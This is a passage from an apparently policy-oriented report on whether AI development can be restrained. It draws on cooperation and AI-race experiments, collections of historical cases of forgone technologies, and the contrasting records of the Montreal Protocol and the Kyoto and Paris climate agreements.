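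The vote lost most of its benefit when it bound only three players and left the other two free to take what they liked. In simulations that drew on the players' choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when everyone was bound, but only 1.5% did when two players were not. Hauser and colleagues compare the weaker rule to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set binding targets for only some countries.

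Other ways to protect later groups have had mixed results. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020), players could punish members of their own generation, which was only partly successful. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), some players had a 50% chance of receiving the pool again themselves. They became more restrained unless they also heard the sound of people chatting, which may have made the group feel too large for their own choice to matter.

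Voting helped because most players already wanted to leave something for the next group. It would not have helped if most had thought the pool was in no danger. A computer also carried out the result, whereas no country has to accept other countries' vote on how much AI it may develop.

### Choosing to be punished

People may accept enforcement voluntarily once they have seen it work. In an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach divided 84 players into seven sets of 12. In each of 30 rounds, every player chose between a group with sanctions and one without.

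Each player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a joint project. The project increased the tokens by 60% and divided them equally among the group. With 12 members, a player got back only 0.13 tokens for each one contributed, so a player earned more by keeping it, although everyone gained if everyone contributed. In the group with sanctions, members then saw what each other member had given. They could spend a token to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one token.

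*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) found that most players at first avoided the group with sanctions, but 93% had chosen it by the last round. In that round, its members gave 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while members of the group without sanctions gave 3.2 and earned 41.9. The most they could have earned was 52 tokens, if everyone gave everything and nobody paid for sanctions, so by then enforcement cost them very little.

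Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication, so the result is fairly solid, at least in Europe. In Oxford only 64% of players ended up choosing sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw players did not earn significantly more by doing so.

This is encouraging for voluntary agreements, but in the game, free riders in the group without sanctions harmed only each other. A country that stays out of an AI agreement could still endanger those that joined.

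### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simulated AI race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told them that they represented companies racing for technological supremacy. About 340 people finished the experiment, and each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute.

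In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

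In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe earn about 7 on average. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does can expect about 99 points, because that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a player gains by being slightly less careful than the rival.

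Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% risk would make people more careful than the 60% risk, but it did not. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The drop from 64% to 56% is uncertain evidence that higher risk makes people more careful, because the researchers added the 10% version months later and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

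A rival's last choice mattered more. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but in the detailed analysis this held clearly only after both players had chosen Safe, and was statistically significant in just one of two versions. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

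The danger in this game was also private, since a reckless winner could lose only their own earnings. The experiment is therefore evidence about competitive pressure, but not about a catastrophe that the players would share.

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that academics have developed since 2019, comes closer to the politics of AI. Participants play government leaders and company executives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the game developers' finding that technology firms in the game generally start to race, and often stress safety to governments while giving it less priority internally. But the game has no comparison groups playing under different rules, and participants may act out the race they have read about in the news.

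### Artificial players

Researchers have also given these games to language models, which are cheaper and faster than human volunteers. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven models through the same AI race. The models could often state the rules but still lose track of the score or miscalculate the payoffs. Even under the same rules, their choices could change when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or changed the answer format. Models that chose Unsafe equally often reacted quite differently to their rivals. Pham and colleagues do not treat the results as a substitute for results from human players.

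The same caution applies to the games about joint targets. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a study in which 35 models made decisions far from what was best for their group. Other simulations use simple programmed learners, as *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) does to study whether a group benefits from paying to learn more about a danger threshold. Researchers can use such simulations to work out what a theory implies, but the simulated players have no real money at stake.

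### From volunteers to governments and companies

Cooperation cost players little in the experiments where it worked best. If everyone in Barrett and Dannenberg's game bought a fair share of 15 chips, each player paid €6, received €7.50 from the group's 150 chips and avoided losing €15. A frontier lab that paused might have to give up billions of dollars, and its executives could lose their jobs to people who promised to go faster. But a real catastrophe would also be worse than anything volunteers have faced in a laboratory, which could make people more careful.

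The volunteers in these games also decided alone, while a head of government has to defend strict limits to voters, companies and the armed forces. None of the games included this domestic bargaining.

Players also trusted the researchers about the danger. Even when they did not know the exact threshold, they all knew there was one, what range it lay in and what would happen if they missed it. With AI, some of the people who would have to agree to stop think the danger is imaginary. An experiment could imitate this by giving players conflicting evidence about the risk and letting them argue over it before they choose.

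## Collections of historical cases, and how rare restraint has been

Volunteers in the experiments above usually risked at most €40, but governments and companies have sometimes passed up billions. Several researchers interested in AI have collected such cases to find out when and why this happens. Their collections differ considerably in what they count as restraint.

### Three cases from AI Impacts

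AI Impacts uses the strictest rule, counting only cases in which someone gave up substantial value because of harms to others. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many candidates they had not yet investigated, from airships to fracking, and three that Jeffrey Heninger had investigated by October 2023.

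| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Climate engineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Human challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards slowed research |

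Human challenge trials show how hard it is to establish even one such case. In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose volunteers to the disease, so the trial needs far fewer people and takes only about two months.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) traces caution about challenge trials to past abuses. From 1954 to 1971, for example, researchers ran hepatitis challenge trials on mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School. Public concern about this and other scandals led the US Congress to pass a law in 1974 that created institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether medical research is ethical.

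In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) argued that challenge trials might speed up the approval of a COVID-19 vaccine by many months. A campaign group found 38,000 people willing to take part. But researchers did not run a challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

Heninger's explanation is that a review board gets blamed if it approves a study that goes badly, but gets little credit if the study succeeds. No one holds the board accountable for deaths caused by delays, and researchers cannot appeal its decisions. A board can therefore resist a temptation that a drug company would give in to.

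It is much less clear how much harm the delay did. Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. If the pandemic's total cost and death toll in the United States were spread evenly over 25 months, two months accounted for $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. But he gets only 20,000 lives when he compares American deaths in the year before vaccines became widely available with deaths in the year after.

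The estimated saving of two months is also doubtful. Heninger assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, yet he puts the shortest preparation time at eight months. If they had started in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November. Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial that same month, so challenge trials would have saved no time. Heninger also considers exposing volunteers directly to sick people, which needs much less preparation and might have saved six months, but he calls this very speculative.

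It isn't obvious that anyone was strongly tempted, either. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions more by launching two months earlier. His colleague Rick Korzekwa, who summarizes the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Even if a technology would bring the public a trillion dollars in benefits, a company is tempted only by the part it can charge for. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

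The restraint was also partial. The review boards slowed challenge trials and made them more careful, but did not end them. According to *Novel Influenza Vaccines*, more than 15,000 people have taken part in such trials, which have involved at least 30 pathogens, and in 2016 American regulators approved a cholera vaccine partly on evidence from them. *Human infection studies* reports that the number of these trials has risen dramatically since 2000.

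### What Korzekwa learned from them

Korzekwa's main conclusion is that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. He thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. Scientists have particular influence while a technology is new, because the public and policymakers defer to what they believe is the scientific view.

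He also found that limits on use can slow development. Producers usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. When regulation and public opposition reduced the number of nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and the plants stayed expensive.

Opponents of all kinds often cite past disasters. Korzekwa cannot tell whether these disasters caused the opposition or only gave existing opponents a memorable argument. The difference matters a lot to anyone who expects an AI accident to change minds.

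### Maas's longer list

Matthijs Maas describes a much broader list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more analysis. He rates each one subjectively on how strong the restraint was and how well the case transfers to advanced AI. The cases include restraint that one party chose alone, restraint that several parties coordinated and restraint that outsiders imposed.

Some of his cases are delays. He recounts in Verfassungsblog that people had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting held up India's nuclear weapons programme.

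Other technologies were considered and then dropped. Treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet, and conflicts of interest among France's elite ended the country's hovertrains.

Maas attributes only a few cases to genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Many of the others would fail AI Impacts' test. The flying shuttle is an example of slow invention rather than restraint, because people can't decline an opportunity they haven't noticed. The sawmills are more interesting, because they suggest that doubt about the law can be enough to deter investors.

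Maas finds the variety of causes encouraging. If technologies have stalled for so many reasons, lawyers who want to slow one down have options besides a treaty. For example, they could try to change how policymakers see the technology or steer investment towards different hardware.

### Harrison's estimates of what protest achieved

In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison asked more narrowly whether protest has ever helped to restrain a technology whose backers had commercial or strategic motives like those behind AI. He chose six cases, spent two to four hours on each, and estimated how much protest had raised the probability of each outcome. He counted open letters and other public advocacy as protest, and disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests himself.

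| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of two climate engineering experiments | 30–60 and 10–30 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Arms control treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
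| National bans on ozone-destroying chemicals, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on those chemicals from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

Jobst Heitzig, a commenter, pointed out a mistake in Harrison's original method, which calculated the effect of protest as 100% minus the probability that restraint would have happened without it. This assumes that restraint was certain with protest, but the fact that it happened doesn't mean it was certain. If a ban had a 40% chance without protest and a 60% chance with it, protest added 20 percentage points, but Harrison's formula gives 60.

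Harrison accepted this and redefined the figures as the difference between the two probabilities. But both probabilities are still guesses, and he chose cases in which the protesters got at least some of what they wanted. A new movement therefore can't use his figures to estimate its chance of success. The studies covered by *Do Protests Work?* depend less on judgment because they are natural experiments, in which something outside the protesters' control, such as the weather, affects turnout. Most of them concern elections, however, rather than technologies.

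### Why nobody knows how often restraint happens

Nobody knows how rare restraint is, because nobody knows how many technologies people have been tempted to develop or how many of those they held back. If Maas's 160 candidates came from 1,000 tempting technologies, the rate of restraint would be 16%, and if they came from 10,000, it would be 1.6%. If only a quarter of the candidates are real cases, those figures drop to 4% and 0.4%. It is also unclear what counts as a case. Italy rejected nuclear power while France built a great deal of it, which could be one case of restraint, a partial case or none.

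Many abandoned projects also leave no public record, and those that do may be unusual. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, compared two sources on abandoned AI systems. They found 91 such systems in one of the sources, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, and 85% of these had already been in use. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 cases, and a shortage of money, time or skills in only four.

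They then surveyed people who work on AI and collected 12 more cases. Most of these projects were abandoned before anyone used them, most often because of technical difficulties, followed by limited resources. The sample is very small, and the volunteers who answered may not be typical. But the contrast with publicly reported cases is what one would expect if journalists report scandals and nobody reports a project that ran out of data. A historian who relied on the public record would miss most abandoned systems and overestimate how often they were abandoned for ethical reasons.

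Maas warns of the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a weapon was never viable when a state in fact gave it up because of its risks. Both mistakes probably happen, and the only good way to tell which is more common is to go through the cases one by one.

One of Maas's examples, the electric car, is disputed. He writes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A commenter, Gietelink Oldenziel, found this deeply implausible and argued that batteries weren't good enough until the recent development of lithium-ion cells.

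The economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) offer a different explanation for the electric car's failure in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, using data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they explain that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not after adjusting for performance, and that in the 1910s they could travel about 90 miles on a charge. But few places outside cities had electricity, and by the time the grid reached the countryside, manufacturers had committed to petrol. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports their estimate that electric cars might have won 68–79% of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier.

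This counts against both Maas's explanation and the commenter's. It also suggests that the case is not an example of restraint, since carmakers were following their profits and no one in any of the three accounts gave up electric cars to protect other people.

### Does every useful technology spread?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks restraint nearly always fails in the end. In a passage from his book *The Coming Wave*, reprinted in *From the Page* (Rowe, 2025), he defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage. He argues from history that "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out foreign technology for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave way. He grants that nuclear weapons are a partial exception.

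His main evidence is a set of 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, from fire to the internet, which, according to Air University's review of the book, "indiscriminately diffused across the globe". But people call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread widely. Such a set could hardly include a technology that somebody had stopped, so it is biased in the opposite direction from Maas's list. Harrison adds that lone inventors developed many of these technologies, whereas a few very large companies are building frontier AI. A government would therefore have fewer developers to regulate, but they would be richer.

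Heninger draws nearly the opposite lesson from history. No American nuclear plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023, because regulation made new plants uneconomical. This required no war or economic collapse, and the rest of the economy kept growing. He thinks ordinary institutions could restrain AI similarly, without the global police state that some opponents of a long pause fear. Innovation tends to cluster in a few places, so rules in one country can slow a whole field, and the researchers do not necessarily move elsewhere.

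He does not think such bans happen by default, and he acknowledges that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. Most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. He admits that AI research is easier to do remotely than most other research, and that a finished system is easy to copy.

Much of this disagreement is about time. Suleyman may be right that useful technologies eventually spread, and Heninger may also be right that people can hold one back for half a century. Someone who wants a few years or decades for safety research only needs Heninger to be right. Suleyman counts Japan's isolation as a failure, but it lasted far longer than anyone in the AI debate is likely to need.

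### What the lists can tell us about AI

The collections are good evidence that a profitable technology can sometimes be held back. They do not support estimating the probability of an AI pause, or Maas's stronger conclusion that the record of restraint is better than one would expect from rational self-interest. A more careful use of them is to identify what the successful cases had in common and check whether AI shares it.

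On that test, AI looks harder to halt than most technologies. Maas thinks states found it easier to give up a technology when it was many steps from completion, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model. It also helped if a single institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it, but in 2022 Maas considered both conditions weak or absent for AI. In its summary, AI Impacts adds that developers will probably find it easier to capture the value of AI than that of nuclear power or climate engineering, which makes the temptation to develop it stronger.

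These cases also count as successes by a lower standard than AI might require. For someone worried about nuclear waste, half as many reactors means roughly half the problem. But Korzekwa points out that if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

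## Why the ozone treaty worked and climate treaties have cut less

Countries have phased out 99.5% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Most of the same governments promised to limit greenhouse gases in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Yet Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, about two-thirds more than in 1990.

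### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the radiation that causes skin cancer.

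Americans bought far fewer CFC sprays once the press reported that CFCs might damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols. Replacing them was easy because pumps, roll-ons and other propellants worked about as well. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans, but most of Europe did much less. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s the world was making about as many CFCs as in 1974.

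The industry fought further limits. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were hazardous, but its chairman dismissed the theory that they damaged the ozone layer as science fiction. The company cut back its research on substitutes after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 made new regulation unlikely.

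In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which provided for research but no cuts. Two months later, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s, a loss now known as the ozone hole.

DuPont backed international limits on CFCs in September 1986. The evidence had grown stronger, but the company also had commercial reasons. It feared a strict American law that would not bind its foreign rivals, and it could hope to sell the substitutes, which were harder to make and more expensive. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

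A year later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still wouldn't stop making them, and in early March 1988 it turned down three senators who asked it to keep its 1975 promise. Later that month, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and within ten days DuPont announced that it would end production. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 the rich countries moved their own deadline up to 1996.

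### Why acting alone already paid

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States led on ozone because doing so served its own interest. He cites US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, in 1985 dollars. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165.

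If the United States had made the same cuts alone, they would still have cost it $21 billion, and the benefit would have been $1.373 trillion, or about $65 for every dollar spent. It therefore did best to make the cuts whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. A firm in the earlier two-firm example is in the same position when the possible disaster is very large. The treaty was still worth having because it added $2.2 trillion to the American benefit at no extra cost.

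These estimates depend on the value placed on lives saved more than a century later. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would have gained $27 billion in benefits by acting alone, at a cost of $21 billion. Reagan's government disliked expensive environmental rules, but Sunstein later argued that Reagan saw that the cancers avoided were enough to justify this one, according to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012).

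Other countries had less to gain from the treaty. Ultraviolet light causes most skin cancer in people with pale skin, and a government whose citizens were just beginning to buy refrigerators had good reason to want the cheapest coolant. If China and India had stayed out of the treaty and produced more CFCs, they could eventually have undone much of what its members achieved.

### How the treaty drew in everyone else

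The treaty made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their refrigerators and other goods that contained CFCs. A non-member could still make its own CFCs, but it lost its best export markets, and this loss grew with each new member. These trade limits are the main reason the treaty avoided the problem in Barrett's theory, in which large coalitions hold together only when they achieve little.

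Poorer countries could also start their cuts ten years later than rich countries, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after making clear that they wanted such help first. Russia missed its 1996 deadline, and foreign donors then paid to close its CFC plants, which shut by the end of 2000.

The schedules began with a freeze and modest cuts, which would not have saved the ozone layer but gave manufacturers time to redesign their products. The treaty was easy to strengthen. As the science and the substitutes improved, members could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list. If they fail to reach consensus on such a change, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, and it binds every member without new ratification.

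It also helped that a couple of dozen chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. Governments could control production at a small number of plants instead of inspecting hundreds of millions of refrigerators. Several of these companies could also make the substitutes, so a phase-out threatened one of their products but not their survival.

The fund is now under some strain. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel estimated the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years.

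### Cheating with CFC-11

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a gas that factories used to make insulating foam. Production for such uses should have ended everywhere by 2010, and countries were reporting almost none. But in May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency, reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and that the increase probably came from eastern Asia.

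The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers that summer, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and wind models to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of new emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest of the increase, partly because large areas of the world have no monitoring station downwind.

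China's government inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. Two studies in 2021 found that global emissions had fallen back by 2019 to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before 2012, and that most of the drop probably came from eastern China. (The remaining emissions come largely from old foam and equipment.)

Verification of the ozone treaty had mixed results. National reports failed completely, and the cheating went undetected for about six years. Independent measurements then revealed it, and publicity was enough to end most of it without trade penalties. The delay did limited damage because ozone loss depends on the total chlorine that builds up over decades. Six years of undetected cheating would matter far more under an AI agreement, and a secret training run releases no gas that foreign stations could measure.

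Members have been slow to fix the weakness. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. In November 2026, treaty members discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed another gas, HFC-23, whose observed emissions still exceed what countries report. They decided only to encourage countries to share their data and to ask for more analysis.

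### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The ozone layer is recovering, though slowly. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment projects that, if policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared.

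The ozone hole varies from year to year with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. NOAA scientists estimate that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak.

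The ozone treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that production for this purpose would decline and that only 0.5% would leak out. Production instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% leaks out. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study which found that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

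### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. It set no limits for developing countries, including China. The American target was a 7% cut. Sunstein reports an estimate that this would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits.

The cost was high because coal, oil and gas supplied most US energy. The benefit was low because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air for centuries and the countries without targets could keep increasing their emissions. On these figures, the United States would have lost by joining the treaty even if every other country had complied, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each player is better off when everyone cooperates than when no one does.

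The legal scholar Daniel Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, objects that Sunstein plays down the differences between the two problems and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. The climate figures are much weaker than the ozone figures, since they come from an economic model of around 2000 and economists have since raised their estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide several times over. But politicians at the time saw the treaty as a bad bargain. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto.

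Enforcement was also weak. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. It could avoid this by leaving the treaty or refusing a new target. Canada was far above its limit when it announced its withdrawal in 2011, and it faced no penalty.

The Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. Countries must report their progress but face no penalty for missing their targets or for leaving. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

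Pledges have nevertheless improved the outlook. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from that November's climate conference, gives a projection of about 2.6°C of warming if countries fully carry out their current plans, down from more than 4°C in earlier projections. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, have grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before.

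It is hard to say how much of this slowdown is due to the agreement, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper in the same years. Fossil fuel emissions in 2026 do not closely follow membership:

| | Share or change in fossil CO2 emissions, 2026 |
|---|---|
| World | Down 0.4% |
| China | Down 0.9% (32% of the world total) |
| United States | Down 1.3% |
| European Union | Down 1.5% |
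| India | Up 4.4% |

The United States is outside the agreement, but its emissions are falling almost as fast this year as those of the European Union, a member, mainly because it is burning less coal after an unusual rise in 2025. The Iran conflict also contributed to the small global decline in fossil fuel emissions by disrupting oil supplies. Total emissions, at 43.3 billion tonnes, are still rising because of fires and deforestation. At the current rate, the world will use up its remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming in less than four years.

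### Companies with nothing else to sell

DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for twelve years, so industry opposition alone can't explain why the climate treaties have done less. The difference is that DuPont had something else to sell to the same customers. An oil company's main assets are its oil reserves, and if people switch to solar power and electric cars, most of the profit goes to other companies. A frontier lab is closer to an oil company than to DuPont in this respect, since advanced AI is its main business.

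From 1989 the Global Climate Coalition, whose members included oil companies, coal producers and carmakers, lobbied against binding cuts and cast doubt on the science. Yet Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2023 that most of the internal projections by Exxon's own scientists since the late 1970s had accurately predicted later warming. BP and Shell left the coalition in the late 1990s, and it closed in 2002, after President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

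Nobody can say whether Kyoto would have passed without this campaign. Coal-mining states and trade unions also feared job losses, and a 95–0 vote suggests the treaty had little support to lose. But the campaign probably made it harder to build support later.

Oil-exporting countries have had even more influence, because UN climate conferences decide by consensus. A few governments can block a text that nearly all the others want, whereas the ozone treaty allows a vote on faster cuts. After the November 2026 conference, the Financial Times reported that the European Union would propose changes to the consensus rule (cited in Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing*, 2026).

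Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but the Carbon Majors database traces about 70% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 producers. The number of emitters therefore matters less than it seems, since governments could in principle control fuel at the mine or the well, as they controlled CFCs at the factory. They rarely try, because they own many of these producers and because the producers' customers would immediately face higher energy bills.

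*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a critique of Sunstein's paper, also argues that a nation's total costs and benefits are a poor guide to what its politicians will do. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) notes that Britain was more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but more willing to limit greenhouse gases. Explanations based on national interests and on company interests both fit this pattern. Britain had a large CFC exporter, ICI, to protect in the 1980s, and by 1997 its power stations were already switching from coal to cheaper gas, which made its Kyoto target easy to meet.

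### Substitutes, treaty design or visible harm?

Efforts to protect the ozone layer benefited from cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, a well-designed treaty and fear of the ozone hole. Climate negotiators in 1997 had none of these to the same degree. Comparing two cases cannot show which difference mattered most, though the order of events offers a little evidence.

The American aerosol ban came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole and nine years before the treaty. Easy substitutes and a plausible theory of harm were therefore enough for the first cuts, at least in a country that expected to gain by acting alone, but not enough to bring in the rest of the world.

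The discovery of the ozone hole may have hastened the treaty, since governments refused to commit to cuts just before it and agreed to them two years later. But when they signed, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence, because the talks relied on global forecasts. Evidence of observed damage had a clearer effect in 1988, when it preceded DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. People can now see the fires, floods and heatwaves that come with climate change, but emissions are still close to their record. Visible harm may speed up restraint that is already affordable, but it doesn't seem to be enough to overcome high costs.

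The effects of substitutes and treaty design are harder to separate, because regulation helped create the substitutes. DuPont neglected its research on substitutes when it expected no new rules and resumed it when rules seemed likely. Similarly, German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy created the large market that brought down the price of solar power. A government that waits for a cheap alternative before regulating may therefore wait longer than necessary.

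The best evidence on treaty design comes from hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs. They don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and both treaty systems have tried to limit them. Under Kyoto, HFCs were one of several gases that counted towards a rich country's total, and developing countries had no limit. World production kept growing. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which set a separate schedule of HFC cuts for every country that ratifies it, with support from the fund. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that production and use peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all members met their first targets.

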